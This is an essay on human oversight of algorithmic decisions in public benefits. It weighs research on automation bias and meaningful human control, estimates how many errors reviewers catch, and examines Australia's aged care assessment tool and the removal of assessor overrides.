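An agency that compared the software only with its old records might have reached the opposite conclusion. In a small set of 90 comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts in 54% and the questions Colorado had originally sent in 31%. But they also preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without help during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. Magesh and colleagues suggest that these adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, free from the pressure of a backlog, or more careful because they were in a study.

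The model may help some staff more than others. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with its help, and the gap in quality between them and their colleagues disappeared. This finding covers only two people, but it would be valuable if it held more widely, because a claimant's outcome should not depend on who handles the file.

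Mistrust can also cancel out the time software is supposed to save. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, describe a Connecticut program that prepared SNAP renewals and flagged those staff did not need to check. The average time to a decision rose. Officials thought poor training had led staff to distrust the program and repeat its work. Some eligibility workers had mistaken a program's notes for those of a colleague who was avoiding work.

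### Ways to reduce deference

One possible remedy is to ask caseworkers for their own decision before they see the system's. This should stop the system's result from anchoring their judgement, but Fogliato and colleagues report that tests of this and similar methods have had mixed results. The caseworker also has to do the whole job first, which removes much of the saving. DWP has a simpler way to avoid deference to the risk score for Universal Credit advances, which is never to show it to staff. This works because the score only selects files for checking, and it would not work for a tool meant to advise the caseworker.

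Another popular idea is to give reviewers explanations of a system's results. People tend to think a system is more accurate if they can understand its explanations, which is a problem when a clear explanation accompanies a wrong result. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can increase overreliance. In Allegheny, the tool gave only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the underlying data might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged staff from opening the original records, which had the correct information.

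Linking each answer to the exact words of the policy, as Gosciak and colleagues suggest, would probably be more useful, because a caseworker could then check the answer instead of deciding whether to trust it. Research has found that citations increase people's trust, but the researchers are still testing whether they reduce caseworkers' mistakes. Citations will not help a caseworker who has no time to read the policy.

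The evidence for warnings and confidence scores is weaker. A general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes may lead people to reject its correct suggestions too. Confidence scores may not improve accuracy if the model and the caseworker tend to be wrong about the same cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research, mostly on cockpit tasks, in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions. A benefits agency could apply this, but requiring staff to give reasons only when they depart from the system, as may happen with Avola, encourages them to defer to it. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all cases would be fairer and would give staff less incentive to agree with the system.

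Finally, an agency could add cases with known wrong results to the queue and count how many the staff catch. The Los Angeles experiment used much the same method and revealed weaknesses that the caseworkers did not know they had. It did not test whether regularly planting errors makes people more alert. Doing so could also backfire, because people who repeatedly see a system make the same mistake tend to stop relying on it. The method is therefore better supported as a way to measure oversight than as a way to improve it.

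An agency that tests its reviewers with planted errors needs to use enough of them to get a useful estimate of the rate at which staff catch errors. If staff catch 12 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The agency must also make sure that no planted error reaches a real claimant.

### The case against relying on reviewers

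In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues that governments have adopted human oversight without checking whether it works. He reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world, 20 of which restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means.

Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what policies requiring human oversight ask of them. This creates a second problem, because officials who believe that a reviewer will catch a system's mistakes may approve a system they would otherwise have rejected. Green writes that oversight then provides "a false sense of security", and that agencies and suppliers can blame junior staff for the harm.

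Green proposes that an agency must justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, does not suit the task or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with human oversight. Otherwise, the agency must provide evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It must then publish the justification, and cannot start using the algorithm until it has gone through public review and received approval.

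Amsterdam's Smart Check would have met part of this standard, because the city tested the model and dropped it when it failed. But the city piloted it on live applications despite objections from benefit recipients, and Green's proposal would have required public approval first.

The evidence from Los Angeles supports Green's first criticism. The evidence from Allegheny fits it less well, because staff there corrected many of the tool's errors, and De-Arteaga and colleagues use the case to argue against full automation. But those staff had records they could check and experience of working without the tool. An agency whose reviewers lack these advantages can't cite Allegheny as evidence that they will do as well.

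Green's second criticism is harder to test because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without the promise of a human reviewer. It is plausible, however, since Michigan and Amsterdam both used the human decision to reassure the public.

### Testing people and software together

Ho and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford University, agree that agencies should test these systems, but they argue from constitutional law. When American courts decide what procedure an agency owes someone before taking away a benefit, they consider the risk of a wrongful loss. An agency that has never measured its error rate cannot know that risk. Ho and colleagues therefore argue that adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates due process. They also argue that the evaluation should cover the software and its users together.

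This is an argument about how courts should read the law, and they have not yet adopted that reading. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that courts hesitate to order agencies to conduct evaluations, and that the main lawsuits over benefit systems have not required them. But a right to a fair procedure does little for claimants if the agency does not know whether the procedure produces correct decisions.

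Their main example of good practice is the telephone helpline of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. After the helpline opened in 1974, Congress asked its audit office to check whether callers were getting correct answers. The first audit, a small one in 1978, found that about 87% of answers were correct. The IRS disagreed with some of the auditors' later methods, so in 1988 it set up its own programme of test calls, which the auditors found reliable the following year. The IRS still measures the accuracy of its answers, and recently reported that about 90% of its answers on tax law were correct.

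In 1989 the IRS also used these methods to test a program that guided employees through the questions they should ask a caller. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy, but auditors found that the IRS had not checked whether employees used the program properly, or at all, so the improvement might have had another cause. The White House budget office refused further funding until the IRS had done more testing. The refusal was sensible, and the case is a useful precedent for benefits agencies because the auditors examined how people used the program as well as how accurate their answers were.

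The federal government has no comprehensive system for testing whether state SNAP and unemployment offices give correct advice by phone. In 2021, independent researchers made 2,000 calls to government offices, and fewer than 40% of their calls to unemployment agencies reached a person.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge the objection that if agencies have to test AI but not the human service it would replace, they may keep a bad human service to avoid the testing. They therefore recommend first measuring how well staff perform, where possible, and matching the amount of testing to the possible harm. A program that reads scanned forms might need only spot checks, while one that decides claims might need a randomised trial. Agencies could run small pilots without a full evaluation if claimants had a reliable alternative.

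Green would give the public more power to stop a system before it launches, while Ho and colleagues worry more about delaying useful systems and put more weight on monitoring after launch. It is reasonable to choose between these approaches based on the risk to claimants. A small pilot that can only speed up payments does not need the same approval as a system that recommends stopping them. Before an agency uses a system that recommends stopping payments on real claimants, it should test whether staff can catch wrong recommendations, because someone who loses their income in a failed trial may not be able to wait for a correction.

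Testing before launch is not enough, as Wisconsin found during the pandemic. The state used a machine learning model to help clear a backlog of 770,000 unemployment claims. The model released payments it classified as likely to be valid and left the rest to staff, so it never refused anyone. State auditors reported projected weekly error rates from 5.5% to 26.8% over six months, although the head of the unemployment division said that the model "made no mistakes".

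Those rates may still have been better than the staff's. Under a federal measure, 29% to 33% of human decisions had problems, but that measure includes procedural faults such as poor explanations, so the figures are not comparable. Wisconsin compared the model's predictions with staff decisions while designing it, but did not properly monitor its accuracy afterwards. The agency rejected the auditors' recommendation to keep testing the model, apparently because it thought this meant retraining it.

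## What a reviewer needs in order to control a decision

An agency that finds its reviewers missing half of a system's errors still has to work out why. The reviewers may lack the skill to spot a wrong result, the time to open the file, or a way to change what the system produced. "Meaningful human control" is supposed to rule out all these failures. Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and that it still has no universally accepted definition. Green makes a similar complaint about government policies on algorithms, which agree that approving every result unread is not meaningful oversight but give no standard for deciding what is.

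### Two tests for a cut in home care

Much of the later work on the idea builds on *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). The two philosophers start with weapons and, like Frota, argue that a person's presence is not enough for control. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that a system responds to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Its results should change when a relevant fact changes and stay the same when only irrelevant ones do. In one example, a program sorted photographs of wolves and huskies very accurately, but by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

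Suppose Ana's mother, Rosa, has cerebral palsy and receives 40 hours of help at home each week. A tool scores her answers to a questionnaire and recommends 25. The recommended hours should rise if her condition gets worse, but should not change if she only moves to another district. A tool that estimated need from past hospital stays could fail in the same way as the wolf program. Rosa may have stayed out of hospital only because Ana sat up with her at night, and Ana's unpaid care would then lower her mother's score.

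As Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a "system" in this theory includes the people and institutions around the software. The whole system can therefore pass even if the tool misses Ana's nights, as long as a caseworker learns about them and can add the hours.

Passing the test does not make a decision fair. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track, and accept that a system under meaningful control can pursue bad goals. If officials want to spend less and design a formula that gives everyone fewer hours, the formula tracks their reasons. Benefits law narrows the choice of reasons, because a statute that grants care according to need makes Rosa's need relevant and the agency's budget irrelevant, unless the law says otherwise.

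Kozlovski objects that the relevant reasons do not always point to one answer. One plan might give Rosa 30 hours of daytime help, while another gives her 22 hours that include two nights. Perhaps neither plan is better, and they are not equally good either, because they suit different ways of living. Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research, but in home care it seems sensible to ask Rosa. If the tool produces a single number, people may not realise that there was a choice to make.

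Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The designers of Rosa's tool may know that it ignores care by relatives but assume that caseworkers will correct for this. Her caseworker may accept responsibility for the decision but believe that the tool has already counted everything. The cut then fails the tracing test, even though people designed the tool and signed the letter, because none of them understood both.

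Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users should check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make this check possible. Before using the tool, Rosa's caseworker would need to find out whether it lets her restore hours.

Neither condition requires a caseworker to decide every claim. A program that raises child benefit on a child's birthday could meet both conditions without a reviewer, if its designers understood the law and accepted responsibility for the results. In home care, however, a questionnaire will rarely capture every relevant fact, so tracking usually depends on a reviewer who can add what is missing.

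### Conditions an auditor could check

Tracking and tracing are too abstract to put in a job description. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an individual overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and intentions that fit the role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the task of monitoring further. The right information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. In a benefits agency, these requirements amount to seven things that an auditor could check.

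| What the reviewer needs | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Legal and practical power to substitute a decision | Enter a different result in a test case and see whether the payment changes |
| The underlying evidence | See whether the reviewer can open the payslips, medical letters and claimant's own account, or only a score |
| Time | Compare the minutes available for each file with the minutes a careful check takes |
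| Knowledge of the benefit programme and the tool | Give reviewers cases with known errors |
| Freedom from penalties for disagreeing | Compare the targets, appraisals and paperwork of staff who agree and staff who disagree |
| A chance to act before harm occurs | Compare the date of the review with the date the benefit stops |
| A record of reasons | Pick decisions at random and see whether the file shows who decided what, and why |

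Power is the easiest of these to fake. Sterz and colleagues call controls that make no real difference, such as a broken stop button, "pseudo-options". Australia's jobseeker penalties had a similar fault. The law let officers decide whether to impose one, but the software did not.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) combines the conditions in the rule that people's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A caseworker who signs Rosa's letter but cannot change her hours has more responsibility than authority. If the caseworker can change the hours but sees only a score, she has more authority than ability.

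Giving people responsibility without a choice may also make them feel less responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a drone crash. Benefits work is very different, but an agency should not assume that signing a decision will make a caseworker feel that it is hers.

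A reviewer most clearly needs evidence when a claimant asks for an explanation. Kozlovski discusses a hiring manager who rejects an applicant because a system recommended it without explanation. The manager can say that he followed the system, but he cannot give the reasons for the rejection, so he is only a messenger. Rosa's caseworker would be in the same position if she saw only the score of 25. An explanation of the score would help her, but she would also need the doctor's letter and Rosa's own account, because these could show what the tool had left out.

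Training should cover the tool as well as the benefit rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases that the trainers know to be wrong. It also says that overriding the system should not hurt the careers of staff whose managers measure them by how much work they get through. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn against productivity targets that reward people for quickly accepting a system's output. A savings target creates a different conflict, because every cut a reviewer reverses takes her further from meeting it.

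Requiring reviewers to justify only their overrides encourages them to defer to the system. But without a record, nobody can later connect an outcome to the human decisions behind it, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider that connection essential for tracing. The agency can avoid both problems by requiring the same record whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees with the system. This takes time, but an agency that cuts someone's care should be able to give reasons anyway.

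The record should also show who was responsible for catching the error. Gaube and colleagues documented the oversight of a hiring system and found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between its two official overseers. Amsterdam's sequence of three employees could carry the same risk if each relied on the others to catch errors.

Timing matters most when a later correction cannot repair the damage. Rosa could fall on the first night without a carer, and restoring her hours a month later would not undo the injury. Her existing care should therefore continue until the reviewer finishes the review.

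Even a reviewer with all of this may stop paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on their account and argues that satisfying, motivating work makes suitable intentions more likely. One feature of such work is feedback, which a benefits agency could provide by telling reviewers what happened to the claimants whose cases they decided.

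### Advice written for benefits agencies

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) applies many of these ideas to public benefits. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties organisation, published it jointly with the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports advocates who fight technology-enabled benefit cuts. Benefit recipients, officials, advocates and legal and technical experts contributed through a workshop. The report's first advice is to consider whether an algorithm suits the task, and not to use one that doesn't.

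If an agency uses an automated system, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want it to state whether staff can replace a result or only adjust it by a certain margin. Staff should see the information the claimant supplied and the system's analysis of it. The number of reviewers should grow with the number of automated decisions, and the agency should not reward speed. The agency should also be able to return quickly to a fully human process if the system fails.

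The boldest suggestion is that agencies should consider presuming in the claimant's favour when they cannot review decisions on time. This would make the agency bear the cost of its delays and give managers a financial reason to hire enough reviewers.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that existing research does not establish which oversight techniques work in benefits, and that it is unclear what training reviewers need or even what skills they should have. They therefore tell agencies to monitor whatever approach they choose. They are less careful when they state that human oversight improves outcomes and cite Green, who mostly found that people cannot do what oversight policies require. They later say, more accurately, that people do not necessarily decide better with an algorithm's help.

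They also argue that agencies should involve claimants from the earliest planning until the system's retirement, because claimants know things that the agency does not. If software matches records across databases, for example, a claimant can see that a matched record belongs to someone else. They want claimants and their advocates to contribute when an agency defines the problem, chooses a supplier, tests the product, prepares to approve it and monitors it in use. People with cerebral palsy might have told the agency that hospital stays were a poor measure of need before it cut anyone's hours.

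Being consulted does not guarantee influence, as Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients found when the city went ahead with Smart Check. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want claimants, or an oversight body they can join, to have formal powers. These should at least include the power to obtain information from the agency and its contractors, even if they do not include the power to approve or reject a system. Participants should also receive fair pay that does not count against their benefits, and may need more than the standard 30 days to comment on a system that took years to develop.

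A panel's right to information is easier to defend than a veto. No panel can give useful advice without the relevant documents, but a small panel may not represent all claimants, including people who would gain from faster payments and have never heard of the panel.

Some errors also need someone more senior than a caseworker to correct them. If a tool regularly underestimates the care that people with cerebral palsy need, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say staff with greater authority should correct the tool, so that caseworkers don't have to fix each decision. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, and distinguish it from real-time oversight of single results.

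### What eight reviewers can do in a month

Reviewers' control over decisions depends heavily on staffing and authority. In a hypothetical agency, software makes 12,000 adverse recommendations a month, of which 10%, or 1,200, are wrong. Eight reviewers have 140 hours each to check all 12,000. That leaves 5.6 minutes a case to open the file, read the evidence, compare it with the rules and record a reason.

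The number of wrong decisions that get past the reviewers is:

errors remaining = N·e·(1 − d·a)

Here N is the number of recommendations, e is the share that are wrong, d is the share of wrong ones that reviewers notice, and a is the share of noticed errors that they correct. Suppose reviewers notice half of the 1,200 errors and correct 80% of those. They then correct 480 errors, and 720 remain. They might leave some noticed errors uncorrected because a supervisor refuses approval or the missing document does not arrive in time. If reviewers have no power to override, a is zero and all 1,200 errors remain, however skilled the reviewers are.

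Because d and a are multiplied together, an agency gains little from improving one while the other stays low. The example agency could reduce the remaining errors in several ways:

- If reviewers could correct every error they noticed, 600 would remain.
- If they noticed 80% of errors and still corrected 80% of those, 432 would remain.
- If the agency halved the software's error rate and reviewers performed as before, 360 would remain.

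Repairing the software helps most in this example and requires no additional reviewers. But the repair may take months, and the agency will keep issuing decisions in the meantime.

Better checking is expensive. Suppose a careful check takes 20 minutes and lets reviewers notice 80% of errors. The agency would need 4,000 hours a month, or 29 reviewers instead of eight. If each costs $6,000 a month, the extra 21 cost $126,000 a month and prevent 288 more wrong decisions, at about $440 each. That is good value if a typical error would take $300 a month from a household for a year. But it may look like a loss in the agency's accounts, where reviewers' salaries are a cost and a benefit wrongly withheld looks like a saving. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise agencies to include the cost of oversight when they decide whether to adopt a system, because that cost will probably offset some of the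 efficiency they hope for.

The agency could instead keep its eight reviewers and delay each cut until one of them had spent 20 minutes on it. They would finish 3,360 cases a month, and the other 8,640 claimants would keep their benefits while they waited. This would protect people like Rosa, but the queue would grow every month, and nine in ten of those waiting would be receiving money or care they were no longer entitled to. The presumption in the claimant's favour therefore works for a temporary backlog, but not for a permanent shortage of staff.

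### Why override rates prove little

How often reviewers overturn recommendations does not prove that they control decisions, because agencies with very different levels of human control could report the same rate. In the example, reviewers overturn 480 of 12,000 recommendations, or 4%. Agencies may be tempted to offer this figure as proof because it is easy to count.

| Agency | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Errors remaining | Correct recommendations overturned |
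|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 1,200 | 480 | 720 | 0 |
| Reviewers override at random | 1,200 | 480 | 1,152 | 432 |
| Better software and perfect reviewers | 480 | 480 | 0 | 0 |

Green points out that public servants often override algorithms in harmful ways, so a higher override rate is not necessarily better. The rate is informative only when someone also knows which results were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues knew which of Allegheny County's risk scores were wrong, so they could show that staff overrode mistaken alerts more often than correct ones.

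A benefits agency can check its reviewers' decisions by asking experienced staff to decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing the earlier result. In a sample of 50 overturned recommendations, all would have been wrong in the original example, but about 45 would have been right if reviewers had overridden at random. The agency also needs to sample accepted recommendations. In 300 of those, it would expect to find about 19 errors in the original example and none if the reviewers were perfect.

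The rate also doesn't measure the size of each change. If the agency lets staff adjust a recommendation by at most 10%, Rosa's caseworker can raise her hours from 25 to 27.5. The agency would record an override, but if the evidence supported 38 hours, Rosa would still get 10.5 fewer hours of care each week than she needs.

Changes in the override rate can still be a useful warning. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that senior staff investigate if overrides suddenly drop. A fall from 4% to 1% just after a software fix may mean fewer errors to correct. If the fall comes just after managers raise the daily quota, reviewers have probably stopped looking for errors.

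## A system whose results assessors cannot change: Australian aged care

In Australian aged care, the law lets staff override almost nothing, so an auditor would learn little from the override rate. Since 1 November 2025, trained assessors have interviewed anyone seeking continuing help at home under the national scheme and entered the answers in a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The program calculates a funding level, the assessor must accept it, and an official issues it as a decision.

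The tool came from a sensible reform. In 2021 a royal commission recommended a single assessment process to replace the separate programmes that older people had to deal with. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, the health department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts in December 2024 to the organisations that carry out the assessments.

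### From an interview to a funding level

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released emails, staff guidance and a consultants' review under freedom of information law. These documents show how the system produces a result. Suppose Rosa lived in Adelaide and were old enough to apply. The program would already have some answers from an initial screening, as the aged care news site HelloCare (2025) reports, and an assessor would ask her the remaining questions. Where her answers called for it, the assessor would also use one or more of 11 validated clinical scales, which are standard tests and questionnaires. The scales used in the tool's trial covered mobility, continence, depression and cognition, and included a cognitive test for Indigenous Australians.

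The classification algorithm then works through three layers:

1. It identifies what Rosa can do for herself.
2. It considers how well her present help meets her needs. Ana's nights at her mother's bedside might count against Rosa here, if the formula treats a need that a relative meets as one that requires no funding.
3. It adds "compounding factors", which make her care more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help.

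The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers. The compounding factors work through regression equations that the Rules omit, an official explained in an October 2025 email. A regression equation gives each factor a weight estimated from past cases and adds up the results.

Rosa could get one of eight levels of Support at Home, a place in the more basic Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or no continuing help. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category for Support at Home, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

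Finally, an official called an assessment delegate approves her access to services under section 65 of the Aged Care Act and decides her level under section 78. The delegate must follow the criteria in the Rules, so if the algorithm has applied them correctly, its result is the only one the delegate can lawfully issue.

The department insists that the tool is not AI, and the audit office also calls it rules-based. That fairly describes how it runs, but people did not write every number in it. Critics explain in Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* that experts looked at assessment answers and scored how much support each person would need. The tool also uses regression equations, so it partly resembles a statistical model and can be wrong about individuals in the same way.

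### What changed on 1 November 2025

Assessors had reason to expect they would keep some discretion. HelloCare reports that a workforce guide from May 2025 let them accept the tool's result or adjust it. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate committee heard the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about a year before the guide. The guide may have described only the arrangements that applied until the new Act began, but it gave assessors little warning of the change.

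Just before the new Act took effect, the department issued a new edition of its assessment manual and prepared talking points for phone calls to the assessment organisations. Staff could still override the tool to recommend short-term restorative care, transition care or end-of-life care. They could also recommend residential care if they did not also recommend continuing home support. They could not override the tool to move someone from level 3 of Support at Home to level 4. The department made no exception for First Nations people, though it advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate scales.

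The department describes an override function, while the Commonwealth Ombudsman finds that assessors have no authority to replace the tool's results. Both can be true because the remaining overrides send a person to a different kind of care. An assessor can recommend the end-of-life pathway for someone who is dying, whatever level the algorithm has produced. But if the same person needs continuing help at home, neither the assessor nor the delegate can raise the level.

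The aged care software has an override function that prompts the assessor for a reason, but the law gives nobody the power to use it on a home support level. Better training or a redesigned screen would therefore not let assessors change the level unless the law also changed. The department told assessment organisations that its position rested on clear legal guidance, and it withheld its legal advice from the papers it released. Australia's jobseeker penalties had the opposite problem, because the law gave officers a choice that the software didn't allow them to make.

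Assessors have some influence over the answers. The department stresses that they use clinical judgement to complete the tool, and choosing and scoring the scales takes skill. But an assessor who thinks Rosa's level is too low can only look for an answer to change. A delegate can request a correction to a wrong answer within 42 days of the decision. Changing a correct answer, as Colorado's caseworkers did, would falsify the record and hide the formula's fault from the people who could fix it.

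From 1 November the department monitored overrides and planned to raise breaches of the guidance with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. It promised to be supportive and invited feedback on the algorithm. Even so, it was treating these overrides as a compliance problem when they could have shown it where the formula fails.

David Pocock, an independent senator, asked officials what the assessors were for if their own view of a person did not count. The aged care consultant Lynda Henderson, a member of a working group that contributed to the tool's design, called the system a fundamental betrayal of what the group had meant to build (HelloCare, 2026). The delegates' position is even stranger than the assessors' because they are legally responsible for choosing a level but have no choice.

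### What the consultants checked

The department cites the more than 22,000 assessments behind the algorithm as evidence that it is right. These assessments come from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed the trial data for the department. It looked at whether the data were complete, whether the scales measured what they were supposed to and gave consistent results, and whether the participants needed more or less support than average.

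Taylor Fry did not review the model that the department was building from these data. Its opinion mainly concerned a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a time without directly affecting anyone's funding, and urged the department not to rely on its opinion alone. Whether the system would perform well enough "to remove the role of a human decision-maker" was outside the review's scope. The department later removed that role for home support levels, but the review is not evidence that this was safe.

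The data were also sparse in places. The scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression were each included in under 3% of the 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most people had not met the criteria for them, which would be a good reason. It is less reassuring that assessors rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important these were. Open Forum's critics suspect that the algorithm underestimates cognitive, safety and complex care needs. The shortage of early cognitive test results does not prove them right, but it makes dementia an obvious place to start checking.

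They also argue that the errors of the 11 scales compound. If each scale were right 95% of the time and errors on one were unrelated to errors on another, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people:

0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57

The real effect is probably much smaller. Assessors use only the scales a person needs, and with four scales the figure is 81%. An error on one scale may also leave the funding level unchanged. A stronger criticism is that no studies have examined how well the tool's results predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them.

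Opposition politicians go further and say that the algorithm was never trialled. The Nationals Victoria's *Coalition puts the care back into aged care* reports that officials confirmed this at a Senate hearing. The department replied by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to change the algorithm. The two sides are talking about different things. In the trial, assessors tried out the questions and collected data for building an algorithm, which is different from running the finished algorithm on new applicants and comparing its results with what experienced assessors would have decided. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman pointed out that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

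The released papers also include a report from user acceptance testing in May 2025. Such tests normally check whether software meets its specification. The unlawful jobseeker software passed tests of this kind, and a home care formula could also pass them while giving people with dementia too little help.

### What the complaints count

Far more people have asked for reviews since the change. A Coalition statement, David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, reports 989 requests in the first five months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. That is about 198 a month against 14, so the statement's phrase "fivefold increase in half the time" if anything understates the rise.

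These figures count requests, however, and a new programme with new funding levels would probably have produced more of them even if the algorithm were perfect. If assessments continued at a rate of 200,000 a year, the 989 requests were only 1.2% of about 83,000 assessments. That small share should reassure the department only a little, because applicants have to ask in writing within 28 days of receiving the decision, and many are frail or ill.

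The outcomes of reviews are more informative. Aged Care Guide gives the following numbers:

| Outcome | Requests | What it may include |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer affirmed the decision | 92 | Results that followed the Rules, whether or not they suited the person |
| Reviewer varied the decision or set it aside | 132 | Wrong answers in the assessment, new evidence, or rules that someone misapplied |
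| Applicant withdrew | 215 | People who obtained a new assessment, and people who gave up |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 | Requests from someone without authority to act for the applicant |

Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions they ruled on, or 24% of the 541 requests in the table. Neither percentage estimates how often the tool is wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to ask for a review and some of the changed decisions will have had nothing to do with the algorithm. The 541 requests are also well short of 989. If they are part of that group, reviewers had yet to deal with many of the rest.

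The number of affirmed decisions may make the algorithm look better than it is. A reviewer who has to apply the same Rules can correct a wrong answer about how far Rosa can walk, but if every answer is right and the formula still gives her too little, the reviewer presumably has to affirm the result.

Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers have a financial interest in higher funding levels, and the examples cannot show how common the problem is. They could still be useful to the department as test cases, since somebody has already explained what they think went wrong in each.

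The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes one such case. The petitioner's partner has a brain tumour and needs physiotherapy to keep walking. The old system placed the partner at level 3 of 4, and the new one at level 3 of 8, which the petitioner says pays for a fraction of the earlier support. This account doesn't show whether an assessor would have chosen a higher level, but an assessor who thought the level was wrong could only have checked the answers.

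### What the Ombudsman found

In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an investigation of the tool. The Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners supported the investigation and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

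In a report published on 26 October, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman was concerned that assessors could not change results they judged clinically inappropriate, and that public information did not adequately explain how a person's answers led to a result. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations on automated decisions from the Robodebt Royal Commission.

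The Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, the official who described the regression equations had written that it was not a black box model, and that independent experts could therefore scrutinise it. Both were right, in different senses. The department's staff can read the equations and work out why Rosa got her level, which would be hard with a large machine learning model, but Rosa and her doctor could not, because the Rules did not include the equations. On 6 October 2026 the department published information about the classification algorithm. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell if it would let independent specialists recalculate someone's level. Recalculation is a good test of transparency because anyone can tell whether the department has passed it.

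The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The report therefore supports the complaint that people who get a bad result have no adequate way to have it changed, but not claims that the tool gives many or most older people too low a level. The lack of an adequate remedy is serious at almost any error rate. If the algorithm gave one person in a hundred too low a level, that would be about 2,000 people for every 200,000 assessments.

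### Limited money and equal treatment

The government has real reasons for wanting fixed results. It says that aged care funding is limited and that standard rules share it out consistently and equitably. If assessors could adjust levels freely, two people with the same needs might get different help because one had a more generous assessor. Assessors also work for many organisations, which makes it harder to keep their standards the same. The department also needs to avoid a slow process. The audit office reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals.

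Funding one person's care may also make another person wait longer. Under pressure from parliament, the government released 20,000 more home care packages, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026), which suggests how much the supply of packages had limited who got help. This trade-off matters most for the priority algorithm, because when a delegate raises one applicant's priority, other people move back in the queue with no assessor to speak for them.

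But the tool treats people alike only in the respects it records. Staff guidance included a suggested answer to the question of whether the algorithm would consider hardship or other extenuating circumstances. The answer described the three layers, which cover a person's abilities, existing help and complexity of care. Two people can match on all of these and still need different amounts of help, for instance because one lives in a house with steep stairs. Giving them the same funding is consistent but hard to call equitable.

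It is also uncertain whether overrides would make the results more accurate. Evidence from Allegheny County is encouraging: staff there had information of their own and corrected many wrong scores. Australian assessors have met the person and often know things the form does not ask about, and many have clinical training. But they are under pressure, and overrides by well-meaning officials have made decisions worse in other fields. Nobody has compared Australian assessors with the algorithm on the same cases, so there is no proof that assessors do better on average, and the main argument for an override is the need to correct particular errors.

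### Rival ways to restore an override

In mid-2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. Opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced the bill, and the Greens and Pocock co-sponsored it. It would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. The governing Labor Party opposed it, according to *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026). The House of Representatives would also have to pass the bill, and the petition's author says the government is blocking it there. On 18 August the Senate also backed a motion demanding that the government abolish the tool, but such motions do not bind the government.

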